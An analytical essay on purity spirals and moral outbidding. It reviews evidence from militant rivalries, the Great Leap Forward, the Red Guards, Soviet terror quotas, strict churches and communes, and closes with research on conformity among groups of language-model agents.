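Mia Bloom applied outbidding to militant organisations in a 2004 article on Palestinian suicide bombing and in the book *Dying to Kill* (2005). On this theory, organisations use attacks to show their resolve or ability to a public that isn't sure which of them represents it best. Those that become popular gain recruits, money and influence. This could explain why attacks continue when they achieve nothing against the enemy, since their main audience is the public.

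The evidence is mixed on whether more competition leads to more violence. In *More Combatant Groups, More Terror?*, Findley and Young (2012) examined terrorism around the world from 1970 to 2004. They found little support for the idea that outbidding increases suicide attacks, and even less when they included all types of terrorism. Several other researchers have found that competition is associated with more violence. But in *Violent competition and terrorist restraint*, Polo and Welsh found that as rebel groups attacked one another more, a smaller proportion of their attacks were against civilians.

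Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, argue that such comparisons can't settle the question, because outbidding can also reduce violence. If one organisation becomes much better at winning support, its rival may stop trying to match it, and the stronger organisation then also has less reason to attack. In an average over many conflicts, these cases could cancel out those in which competition increased violence.

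They tested this on Hamas and Fatah, whose rivalry gave rise to the theory. In their model, each organisation decides every month whether to attack, weighing the costs against the popularity it expects to gain. They fitted the model to data on attacks and Palestinian public opinion from 1994 to 2018. Fatah was 34% more violent than it would have been if it had expected no attacks from Hamas. Competition from Fatah made Hamas about 4% less violent between 1994 and 2001, when Fatah was far more popular, but more violent after that.

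Hamas could carry out attacks more easily, but Fatah gained more support from each one. In the model, making Hamas more competitive increased violence by both organisations, while making Fatah more competitive reduced it.

This is a good answer to people who dismiss outbidding because of a weak correlation, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If more competition can lead to more violence, less violence or no change, a cross-national comparison can't provide evidence against the theory. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco partly address this problem by showing that their model fitted the data better than a model without competition for support and better than a tit-for-tat model. But they studied only one rivalry, and the 4% reduction is small.

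Violence is also an imperfect measure of what a group demands of its members. An organisation can attack more often without requiring more devotion from each member, and none of these studies measured what members had to do to stay in good standing.

### What decides between escalation and restraint

The effect of outside competition depends largely on whether members show their loyalty in ways that help the group compete. If soldiers prove their loyalty by training harder, their rivalry may strengthen the army, and having an enemy gives them no reason to stop until they are exhausted. If they prove it by fasting, or by denouncing capable officers for impure opinions, the army gets weaker. Outside competition should therefore be better at stopping useless displays of loyalty than at keeping useful ones from going too far.

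How strict a group becomes also depends on its audience. A party that needs votes from people with many different concerns can lose support by becoming stricter on one of them. Organisations that seek the favour of a single judge have less reason to hold back, as when Red Guard factions competed to prove their loyalty to Mao. The Palestinian case suggests that competition can sometimes calm when one organisation has a clear lead, depending on which organisation it is and what gives it the advantage.

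Members must also be able to act on the danger. A commander who sees that fasting is losing the war might ban it, and members who don't want to starve might join a rival group. If nobody can do either, only defeat ends the fasting, and defeat may come too late to restrain anyone. If members can add a day to the fast every month, it could reach ten days well before the group's next war.

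## What do documented human cases show?

The models show that competition for standing could raise a group's demands, but not that it ever has. Three historical episodes left enough records to check: China's Great Leap Forward, the Red Guards of the Cultural Revolution, and the Soviet terror of 1937 and 1938. For each, the questions are what the norm was, who gained by exceeding it, whether it rose step by step, what ended the escalation, and what besides competition for standing might explain it.

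### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward began in 1958 as Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China and multiply its harvests within a few years. The norm among Communist Party officials was enthusiasm for the plan. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had wanted to go more slowly, and Mao made them confess that they had been wrong. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that several cautious local leaders lost their posts, including the head of Henan province. Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao, rose to the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party.

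Officials displayed their enthusiasm by reporting impossible harvests, which people called sputniks after the Soviet satellites. A commune in Henan started the contest on 8 June 1958, and others soon beat its record. Converted from the Chinese units that Fan and colleagues give, some of the claims were:

| Date in 1958 | Crop | Province | Claimed yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat | Henan | 15 |
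| 18 June | Wheat | Hubei | 33 |
| 30 June | Wheat | Hebei | 38 |
| 22 September | Wheat | Qinghai | 64 |
| 12 July | Rice | Fujian | 25 |
| 5 September | Rice | Guangdong | 453 |

China's average yield for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare, so even the first claim was nearly ten times the average.

Each new record has to beat the last, however, so the table doesn't prove that ordinary reports were rising too. Fan and colleagues' figures for 1958 show that all 22 provinces they cover overstated their output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that the national figure was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959. The evidence for a step-by-step rise is therefore good for the summer of 1958 but poor after that.

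Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete, so an official's standing depended on how his grain report compared with his neighbours'. Although grain can be weighed, it was hard to show that a report was wrong. The state had closed the private markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage. The press printed only successes, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

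The state based its grain quotas on these reports, so exaggerating the harvest left peasants with less food. According to He and Wu, the state demanded 80–90% of any surplus. For example, a county might harvest 100 units and need 80 for food and seed. If it reports the truth, the state takes 80% of the surplus of 20, which leaves 84. If it reports 150, the state takes 80% of a reported surplus of 70, which leaves 44. Officials who had exaggerated then had to find the grain. They accused peasants of hiding it, ransacked their homes and cut off their rations. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from about 16 million to over 30 million.

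In the fasting game, escalation stopped when another day became too hard for the person fasting. An official who added a tonne to his report did not go hungrier himself, so this limit did not apply to him.

### Whether ambition drove the officials

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tried to measure which officials stood to gain. They compared provinces by their leader's rank on the party's Central Committee, where alternate members ranked one step below full members. Promotion to full membership brought far more power, status and privilege. Full members had less chance of further promotion, because the Politburo was practically closed to anyone without a distinguished record from before the 1949 revolution. If ambition made officials radical, alternate members should have been more radical than full members.

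Kung and Chen measured radicalism by how much excess grain the state took from each province. The excess was about 3% higher under alternate members than under full members, and about 1.11 more people per thousand died. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. In a passage quoted in Abandoned Footnotes' *Careerists and Ideologues in China's Great Leap Famine* (2011), they also reported that officials became less radical once they had no realistic chance of rising further. Ideology would be a poor explanation for this, since a promotion shouldn't weaken anyone's faith in communism.

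The American Political Science Review, which published the study, later issued an *Expression of Concern* (2023) describing possible errors in how Kung and Chen reported some of their models and calculated some of their indicators, which make the core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis. Those precise percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

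Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tried again with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The lowest-ranked full members and the highest-ranked alternates were probably similar in most respects apart from their membership. The difference in procurement between them was three times as large as the difference between all alternates and all full members. This supports the ambition theory, but it comes from one of the original authors, and a country with fewer than 30 provinces can't have had many leaders near the cut-off. For more on the errors, the journal refers readers to this article and to one by Yang, Xu and Tao, whose title turns the original into a question: *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?*

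Even a reliable difference between the two ranks could have another explanation. Alternate members of the Central Committee may have taken more grain because they felt less safe. In 1957 and 1958 the party purged a number of provincial leaders, including four alternates.

### Whether fear did

He and Wu tested the effect of fear with data on the Anti-Rightist Campaign. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, disliked what he heard, and had nearly half a million people branded as "rightists". Many lost their jobs and went to labour camps. Criticising the grain policy was one of the main reasons people were targeted. He and Wu found the number of victims in 1,389 counties and looked at what happened there during the Great Leap Forward.

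The study compared a county with 226 victims, more than in three-quarters of counties, with a county that had 55, more than in only a quarter. Officials in the first county were 11 percentage points more likely to leave people with less than 165 kilograms of grain each for the year, roughly a subsistence ration. The death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand in the first county, compared with 26 in the second. The first county was also more likely to have a record harvest reported in the party newspaper, but only by about two percentage points, and this estimate is statistically weak.

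He and Wu ruled out some other explanations. Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, had no such effect. The result also held in counties where a new party secretary had taken over after the purge, so it doesn't just reflect zealous individuals who first purged their colleagues and then starved the peasants. Their comparison of counties on either side of the old civil war front is less convincing. Its estimate of the effect on deaths is nearly nine times the main one, and the party had governed the counties on one side for longer, which could have affected the famine in other ways.

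Fear is an alternative explanation to ambition, but it can also drive moral outbidding. If a ruler punishes everyone who reports less than 100, frightened officials will report 100 and stop there. If he punishes whoever reports the least, 100 is safe only until the others report 101, so the numbers will climb even if nobody expects a promotion. Mao compared officials with one another and removed the cautious ones, which is closer to the second rule.

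Many officials probably didn't believe their own reports. Provincial officials decided how much grain to sell back to hungry peasants, while Beijing decided how much to move out of each province. Fan and colleagues found that in 1959 the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more grain back, but Beijing gave them no systematic relief until 1961. Provincial leaders apparently knew that people were starving even as they reported plenty, which is a case of preference falsification.

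Fan and colleagues also conclude that Mao didn't know how bad the famine was, which is more debatable. A few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959, and the central government told the officials concerned to find their own solutions. The leaders also knew that the harvest figures were inflated. In November 1958 the vice-premier responsible for agriculture allowed for exaggeration but still promised at least 375 million tonnes of grain, when the real harvest was about 200 million.

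National leaders, not the officials, ended the contest. In October 1960 Mao learned of the famine in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died, and he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report back. Early the next year his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent time in his own home region and found famine there too. The government then reduced procurement, sent migrant workers back to the farms and imported 5.81 million tonnes of grain in 1961, up from 66,300 tonnes the year before.

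Competition among officials explains only part of the disaster. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, and collective farming gave those who stayed less reason to work hard. Harvests would have fallen even if every official had reported honestly. Competition explains the false reports and some of the excess procurement, which made the shortage much worse.

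### Red Guards who could not afford to lose

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution and encouraged students to attack those he accused of betraying communism. The students formed groups of Red Guards, whose norm was devotion to Mao. Haynes counts this as a purity spiral. Devotion had no upper limit, nobody could be sure what Mao wanted, and a student who beat a supposed enemy could claim to be more loyal than one who held back. ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds* describes a woman named Chang who was keen to be a Red Guard. She believed people could be devoted to Mao without violence, but was afraid of what might happen to her if she objected.

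In *Fractured Rebellion*, the sociologist Andrew Walder (2010) argues that "conservative" and "radical" Red Guards split because they were drawn into a conflict among China's leaders, with each side believing it was doing what Mao wanted. He rejects the class explanation that scholars long preferred and that he once shared. It held that conservatives came from families that benefited from the system, while radicals had grievances against it. When Walder read accounts that students in Beijing had written at the time, he found that the leaders of both sides came from the same backgrounds. Walder and Chu (2020) report that a decade of detailed histories has further undermined the class explanation.

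A student's starting position could predict little about which side he later took. *Passion, Reflection, and Survival* describes how Kuai Dafu and Wang Fan, two students at Qinghua University, were both labelled counter-revolutionaries despite having very different backgrounds. Wang joined Kuai's small Red Guard group and became one of its best writers. When the group came to dominate the university, Wang left because he disagreed with Kuai's methods, and the two later fought on opposite sides in an armed battle. Wang's departure looks like evaporative cooling, but he joined a rival group instead of going home.

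According to Walder, students kept fighting because losing was too dangerous. The authorities punished political mistakes so severely that someone on the losing side might go to prison or a labour camp. Suppose a student would lose 100 points if defeated and 5 points by fighting for another month. He should fight on if this improves his chance of avoiding defeat by more than 5 percentage points. If he would lose only 20 points if defeated, he would need an improvement of more than 25 percentage points. Harsh penalties for losing can therefore prolong a conflict, even if nobody in it wants to look purer than anyone else.

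In the summer of 1966 a vocal group of students from China's best high schools repeatedly condemned the movement's thuggish behaviour, and some Communist leaders supported them. If a purity spiral were the main cause of the violence, these students should have lost standing to more extreme peers. Walder instead attributes their difficulties to Mao, who thought that such complaints restricted "the masses" and wanted more chaos.

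Walder makes a strong case that a contest over loyalty didn't create the factions, but his explanation allows for such a contest within each faction. He notes that the leadership's signals were often contradictory and sometimes reversed without warning, so nobody could settle an argument about what loyalty required. Showing a purity spiral would require evidence that a faction came to demand more of its own members and rewarded the strictest. The growing violence between factions doesn't show this. It continued for almost two years, until Mao sent in the army and then sent nearly all the student Red Guards to work on farms.

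### Soviet officials who asked for higher quotas

In the Soviet terror, regional officials asked for permission to kill more people than Moscow had ordered. *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov, 1937) reproduces Order No. 00447, which Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, signed on 30 July 1937. Ezhov claimed that enemies of the state were hiding throughout Soviet society. His targets included former kulaks (peasants the state considered wealthy), church activists, former members of the opposition and criminals. The order gave each region one quota for executions and another for long sentences in camps and prisons. Panels of three officials, called troikas, decided the cases with very little procedure.

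The norm was vigilance, and officials could demonstrate it by finding more enemies. The original quotas were 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences within four months. Gregory calculates in *Lenin's Brain* that this required 883 executions every working day. But the operation lasted more than a year and, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, regional officials kept asking for increases, and the troikas eventually sentenced 767,000 people, of whom 387,000 were shot. Executions reached five times the original quota while prison sentences doubled, which raised the share of victims sentenced to death from 28% to about 50%.

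Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017) reports at least 1.7 million arrests and more than 700,000 executions across the Great Terror as a whole, in 1937 and 1938.

The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) includes one of the requests. On 4 February 1938 Yuly Kaganovich, the party secretary in Gorky, sent Stalin an encrypted telegram. He reported that his troika had filled its quota by sentencing 9,600 people, and that up to 9,000 more "anti-Soviet elements" were on the region's register. He asked for another 3,000 executions and 2,000 prison sentences, and for more time.

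The former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky thought such officials wanted to show their zeal by exceeding the plan, as they would with grain or milk. The Hoover Institution writes that the limits "were forgotten as regions competed for higher victim totals". The account by He and Wu, which cites Gregory, also describes officials vying to expand their quotas, but attributes this to fear. An official who had seen colleagues arrested could reasonably worry that he would be taken for an enemy himself if he found too few.

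The telegram alone doesn't show competition, because Kaganovich mentions no other region and justifies his request by the number of people on the register. If most regions were making similar requests, he may have gained nothing beyond avoiding the suspicion that would fall on an official who stayed silent. It would help to know whether officials who asked for more were more likely to survive or win promotion, and whether they asked for more after hearing what their neighbours had done.

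Moscow also controlled the process much more closely than Beijing controlled the harvest reports. Stalin began it on 2 July by telling regional leaders to submit lists of enemies. Officials had to ask Moscow for higher quotas, and it could refuse. A Politburo resolution of 31 January 1938 (also in Bukovsky Archive, 2017) extended the troikas' work in some regions and required the others to finish by 15 February within their quotas. Gorky was apparently among the regions that had to finish, since Kaganovich asked for his extension four days after the resolution. Stalin ended the operation with a single telegram on 17 November.

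Stalin excused the excesses by blaming mavericks in the secret police, which is a good reason to be careful with any account in which local zeal drove the killing. Rivalry or fear among officials may explain part of the increase in numbers, but Stalin's orders explain why the operation happened, whom it targeted and when it stopped.

### Where the ruler explains more

The Great Leap Forward is the case that best fits a purity spiral. Officials openly topped one another's harvest claims within days or weeks, and they knew that Mao promoted enthusiasts and removed sceptics. He wanted large harvests, but officials reached the figure of 453 tonnes of rice per hectare by competing with one another, without any order from him to report it.

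The Soviet case is a weaker fit because much of the terror came from a leader's orders, with Moscow setting the quotas and authorising increases. Officials may well have tried to outdo one another within the limits Stalin allowed. The Red Guards are the weakest case of the three. Their violence escalated, but Walder's explanation doesn't depend on anyone gaining by being the most devoted.

Even the best case, the Great Leap Forward, is rather different from the models. In the runaway game, many people choose whom to follow and anyone can attack anyone else. Chinese and Soviet officials were trying to please one man who could end their careers or their lives, and most of the suffering fell on people outside the contest. The Great Leap Forward is therefore better evidence about hierarchies than about groups of equals. The knitters had no such ruler, and most of the harm from their quarrel fell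 on the knitters themselves.

Abandoned Footnotes suggests that a dictator who demands radicalism tends to end up with careerists, rather than the true believers that evaporative cooling leaves behind. Principled communists have their own ideas about communism, so they sometimes object and lose their posts, while careerists will say whatever the dictator wants. When he dies, the careerists are tired of proving themselves and choose a successor who will let them stop. This might explain why calmer governments followed Stalin and Mao, although the writer isn't sure the theory is right.

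### Cases chosen because they ended badly

People remember all three episodes because of their victims, so the episodes are a poor guide to how often competition over loyalty leads to disaster. Suppose officials compete to look loyal in 1,000 organisations but not in another 1,000, and 10 organisations in each group end in catastrophe. Competition then makes no difference to the risk, but a historian who studied only the 10 catastrophes with competition would find that catastrophe followed competition every time.

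Comparisons within a single disaster partly avoid this problem. He and Wu included counties that the famine barely affected as well as those it devastated, and Kung and Chen compared provinces with different outcomes. Such comparisons can show what made the disaster worse in some places, but not how often a country with ambitious and frightened officials has such a disaster.

China itself had handled an earlier bad harvest differently. In 1954 floods ruined the crop in Hubei, which normally sent grain to other provinces. The state cut its procurement there from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain in. The same party was in power, with much the same hierarchy and presumably many ambitious officials, but news of the bad harvest still reached Beijing. By 1959 Mao had punished leading officials for caution and rewarded others for enthusiasm. The contrast suggests that ambition among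 officials wasn't enough on its own to keep bad news from Beijing, and that how Mao treated such news mattered a great deal.

The surviving records are selective as well. Local histories in China often leave out the victims of political campaigns, and He and Wu found figures for only 1,389 of the 2,062 counties in their data. They found no sign that the missing counties had different death rates during the Leap, but they couldn't make a similar check for contests that faded early. If an official slightly exaggerated his harvest in an ordinary year and his neighbours didn't try to outdo him, historians would find little record of it. To estimate how often these contests reach extremes, a researcher would have to choose which organisations to study before knowing how their contests ended.

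## Why do most demanding groups stop short of a spiral?

Monasteries, strict churches and Hutterite colonies ask a great deal of their members, often for generations, without asking for more each year. Nobody has counted how many demanding groups avoid a purity spiral, but stable ones are common enough to need explaining. Part of the explanation is that each further demand is harder to meet, as in the fasting group, which stopped when another day became too hard. But members may also have good reasons to prefer their strict standard to either a looser or a stricter one.

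### Why members might choose a strict church

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) tries to explain why religious groups with strange rules and seemingly wasteful prohibitions keep succeeding, even if their members are perfectly rational. Iannaccone, an economist, treats a religion as a club whose members produce its benefits for one another. A service is more inspiring when the pews are full and people sing, and a sick member is better off if others visit. This attracts free riders, who enjoy the benefits and contribute little. A church can't easily measure people's effort, but it can demand a visible sacrifice, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up alcohol, which keeps half-hearted people away. The sacrifice also makes those who stay take part more, because someone who can't go to the pub has fewer other things to do.

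Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 devout people and 50 lukewarm ones can join a church. Devout members put in 10 hours a month and lukewarm ones 2. For every hour the average member puts in, a devout member gains 1 point and a lukewarm one 0.3. Members lose no points for the hours they put in themselves. The church can also impose rules that take the same number of points from every member.

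| Burden of the rules | Lukewarm people who join | Average hours | Net gain for a devout member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The devout do best when the burden is 3, which is just enough to keep every lukewarm person out. A burden of 2 is worse for them than no rules, because it hurts everyone and most of the lukewarm still join. Beyond 3, more strictness only hurts the devout, and beyond 4 they would be better off in a church without rules.

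So the devout would vote for a strict church but against a stricter one. The fasting group never held such a vote, and its members raised the standard by outbidding one another. The same could happen to a church at its best level of strictness if someone who observed a burden of 4 won admirers by denouncing everyone who stopped at 3. Iannaccone's model explains why a strict standard can be stable if the group controls its own rules.

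A laboratory experiment tested the idea (Oxford University Press, 2013). Participants could keep their money or contribute it to a group account, where it grew and benefited the whole group. They could also choose their group, and in "high sacrifice" groups each dollar they kept was worth only 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who entered had less to gain by keeping their money. The sacrifice therefore increased cooperation among strangers who shared no creed. This makes it more plausible that the model also applies to fraternities, political parties and work groups, as Iannaccone suggests. It doesn't explain why many churches become more relaxed as they get older and larger.

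### What happened to strict communes

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected historical data on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. A commune fails unless its members work for one another, so communes are a good place to test whether sacrifice helps. Sosis and Bressler recorded the constraints and rituals that each commune imposed, from giving up certain foods to abstaining from sex or cutting ties with the outside world.

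Religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer than those with fewer, but secular communes showed no such difference. Sosis argues that people accept an arbitrary rule more readily if they think it is sacred. Patheos' *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail* (2009) adds that a secular commune has to give practical reasons for its rules, and that its members can expect no reward after death.

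A simpler reason for the difference may be that the secular communes varied too little in their number of requirements for any effect to show. According to Patheos, 90% of them had five or fewer, while half of the religious communes had six or more. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a commune that lasted 50 years had more time to add rules and leave a record of them.

In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) questioned whether religion itself helps communes survive. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 85 disbanded. 86% of religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics. Communes were more likely to survive if they were older or larger, or if they owned their land. Three rough measures of strictness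 (charging a fee to join, sharing income and living in the countryside) had no significant effect.

This is weaker evidence against strictness than it sounds. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 233 communes. Communes that charged a fee had about twice the odds of surviving, and those that shared income had less than half the odds, but either result could be due to chance. Bader and colleagues also had to drop 96 communes they couldn't trace, many of which had probably folded.

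Adjusting for size may hide part of religion's effect too. Dunbar and Sosis (2018), in *Optimising human community sizes*, found that a religious ideology seems to help larger communities stay together longer. If religion helps communes stay large, and their size helps them survive, then comparing only communes of the same size leaves out this benefit of religion.

The nineteenth-century data suggest that a religious group can ask a lot of its members and still last. But none of these studies followed a group's demands over time, so they can't show what stopped the demands from rising.

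### Resentment of people who do too much

Moral outbidding works only if people reward those who go further, but people often resent them instead. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked 47 students who ate meat for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous".

The students rated vegetarians as slightly more moral than other people, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. But they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. Students who expected a bigger gap tended to use more negative words.

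A second study, with 255 students, tested whether feeling judged caused the hostility. Students who first thought about how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians less favourably than students who rated them first. The difference was 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, so the effect seems real but small. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) point out that 53% of participants in the first study wrote only neutral or positive words, although other researchers cited that study as evidence of strong bias. Minson and Monin themselves describe the attitude as ambivalent.

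In some places people will also pay to punish those who are generous. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run in 16 cities, with 1,120 students in total. Students in groups of four each received 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing benefited the group but left the contributor with less. After each of ten rounds, members could give up one token to make another member lose three.

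People everywhere punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also heavily punished those who contributed as much as they did or more. Contributions were much lower where this was common. In Boston, where it was rare, people contributed an average of 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18 with it. In Athens, they contributed 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it.

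Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators, since people who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators in the next round. In most cities, the largest contributors received less of this punishment than more modest contributors did. The experiment therefore doesn't show a special dislike of the most generous, though Herrmann and colleagues think some low contributors may have resented being shown up.

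Competition for standing may strengthen this resentment. Pleasant and Barclay found in 2018 that people punished high cooperators more when the punishers were competing to be chosen as partners. Some generous people seem to expect resentment. Nichola Raihani found that donors on a fundraising website tended to hide their names when their gifts were unusually small or unusually large.

The fasting game leaves out resentment, but it is easy to add. Suppose everyone fasts for one day and a tenth of the group starts fasting for two. Each two-day faster has ten followers, worth 10 points in total, and bears an extra burden of about 2.2 points. Suppose also that each of the others attacks one two-day faster for showing off, so that each two-day faster receives nine attacks. If an attack takes away 0.5 points, they still gain 5.5 points before the burden, so the second day is worthwhile. If it takes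 away 1 point, as much as a follower adds, they gain only 1 point, which is less than the burden, so they should stop at one day.

The Athens results suggest that resentment holds back useful generosity as well as useless display. It also works only when people can express it safely. Meat-eaters can laugh at vegetarians because most of their friends eat meat. In a group where everyone has to look devoted, mocking the member who fasts for two days might look like a lack of devotion.

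### Ceilings and referees

A fixed ceiling stops members from going further. A church that asks for a tithe, a tenth of each member's income, sets an amount that counts as enough. In the token experiment, nobody could contribute more than 20 tokens, so once a group averaged 18, members had little room to stand out. The evidence for ceilings is mostly indirect like this, because the research on communes doesn't compare groups with and without them.

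A ceiling on one display also leaves people free to compete on others. Someone who can't give more than a tithe can still pray longer or find fault with how other people dress. A ceiling also has to be firm to work. The Soviet quotas for executions were supposed to be limits, but officials could ask Moscow to raise them.

An authority can help by deciding what the standard means, so a member who invents a stricter reading gains nothing. Bader and colleagues cite earlier researchers who thought religious communes avoided many of the quarrels of secular ones because their members accepted a religious hierarchy. Their own data provide little support for this, since about 86% of communes with a recognised leader survived, compared with 82% of those without one, and the difference could easily be chance. However, they couldn't measure how good the leaders were, and other research has found that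 oppressive leaders drive members away.

An authority responsible for everyone also has a reason to be moderate. *An Economic Theory of Church Strictness* (2001) argues that this is why state churches tend to be lenient. They care about the total welfare of their members, who don't dislike excess strictness and excess laxity equally. If members' preferred levels of strictness are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each point of excess strictness bothers them twice as much as a point of excess laxity, total welfare is highest at about 3.3, where twice as many members find the church too lax as too strict.

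Mao was also an authority, but he made the contest over grain reports worse by rewarding enthusiasm. An authority can restrain a spiral only if it is willing to tell people they have done enough and its answer stays the same from month to month, and the Red Guards could never count on either condition.

### Leaving, and having somewhere else to go

If members can leave easily, a group that needs them can't demand too much. Losing members is a serious threat to communes, because small ones are more likely to fail. In the analysis by Bader and colleagues, a commune had about 28% lower odds of surviving than an otherwise similar one twice its size.

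But departures can also make a group more extreme, by evaporative cooling. In the earlier example, the group of ten began with a standard of 3.3, or 60% of their average tolerance. That standard rises to 3.9 if the two least devoted members leave, but falls to 2.7 if the two most devoted leave to found something purer. Exit should therefore make a group less extreme when its zealots have an attractive alternative, and more extreme when its moderates do. If the zealots' new group is much stricter than the old one ever was, their exit may moderate the old group while radicalising those who left.

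The survival data can't show what happens when people are unable to leave, because the directories Bader and colleagues used listed only communes that let members leave.

Friends, work or a second community elsewhere make it easier to leave, and they also protect people who stay. Suppose a member of the fasting group spends half her life in other circles, so that a follower is worth only 0.5 points to her and an accusation takes away only 0.25. If everyone is in her position, the largest sacrifice that outrage is certain to produce falls from 2.41 points to 1.21, which is less than the 2.3 that the one-day fast and its accompanying outrage require. If nobody is fasting at the start, the fast would then spread to only about 22% of the group instead of to everyone.

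Research on conversion gives this some support. In Lofland and Stark's well-known model, people join a group only when their attachments to its members outweigh their attachments to outsiders. If the ties inside weaken, outside contacts can draw members away. But a spiral can remove this protection, because giving up outside friends is a good way to show devotion. Some nineteenth-century communes required members to give them up.

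### Finding out what others think

Members may go along with a strict standard because they overestimate how harshly others would judge them. Minson and Monin found such an overestimate in a follow-up survey of 67 people, 24 of them vegetarians. On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to 3 (extremely moral), meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate them at −1.14, but vegetarians actually rated them at −0.33.

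A private ballot or an anonymous survey could correct such errors. It should work best where most people are pretending, as the conformists in the wine-tasting experiment were. If 70% of members secretly think that one day of fasting is plenty, they would learn from the published result that most of the group agrees with them. But the follow-up survey didn't test whether learning the truth changed anyone's behavior. The group must also be willing to hold a ballot, which could reveal that the zealots have more support than the moderates had hoped.

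### Groups that destroy themselves

Some groups may spiral and disappear before anyone studies them. Many communes disband within a few years of founding. *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, found strong evidence that communes become less likely to disband as they mature, then more likely again in old age. In the modern data, each additional year of age was associated with about 8% better odds of surviving the next five.

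Little evidence suggests that excessive demands cause young communes to fail. When Bader and colleagues asked failed communes why they had ended, one blamed the sale of its land and another the family commitments of its key members. A third blamed poor leadership and having no way to resolve conflicts, which is consistent with a purity spiral but doesn't show that one occurred.

If spirals do destroy groups quickly, however, they are more common than they look. Suppose 20 of 100 new groups fall into a spiral and have a 50% chance of collapsing each year, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. After five years, about 62 of the 80 remain, but probably at most one of the 20. A researcher who visited the survivors would conclude that demanding groups almost never spiral, although a fifth of the original groups had. Early collapse keeps spirals rare among old groups, but members of a new group can't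 rely on it to protect them.

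## Do AI agents in groups drift to extremes or favour their own side?

A researcher studying AI agents can start hundreds of groups at once and record every message. She can count the groups that fail, so she doesn't have to rely on those that survive, and she can rerun the same groups with one thing changed.

Most of the agents in these experiments run on language models, which are trained to predict text. Researchers have tested whether such agents follow a majority, whether a few extremists can move the others, and whether agents favour their own side or fight. Any of these behaviours could contribute to a purity spiral, but a spiral also requires moral outbidding, in which agents gain by being stricter than one another.

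### Following the majority

In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people who heard everyone else in a group give the same wrong answer went along with it about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which compares language models with this figure. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a model answering alongside six other agents also conformed, and did so more as more of them agreed with one another.

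De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how conformity affects a whole group. They ran groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. Each agent supported one of two positions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At every step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' positions and asked it to choose between the two. They tested nine models, including versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and 100 pairs of positions, on topics from immigration policy to pizza versus pasta.

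One formula fitted nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses position A is

½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where *m* is A's lead (the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B), *h* is the model's own leaning towards A, and *β* is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, it chooses A only 8% of the time. A group that starts this way settles with about 94% supporting B, although every member leans towards A. If *h* were 0.3, the group would eventually switch to A. The switch happens only when *h* is above about 0.27 if *β* is 2, or above 0.43 if *β* is 3, so agents that conform more can keep supporting B despite a stronger leaning towards A.

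Groups of real models got stuck in the same way. When groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. But on energy, groups running the same model always returned to renewables. According to the formula, groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with OpenAI's model.

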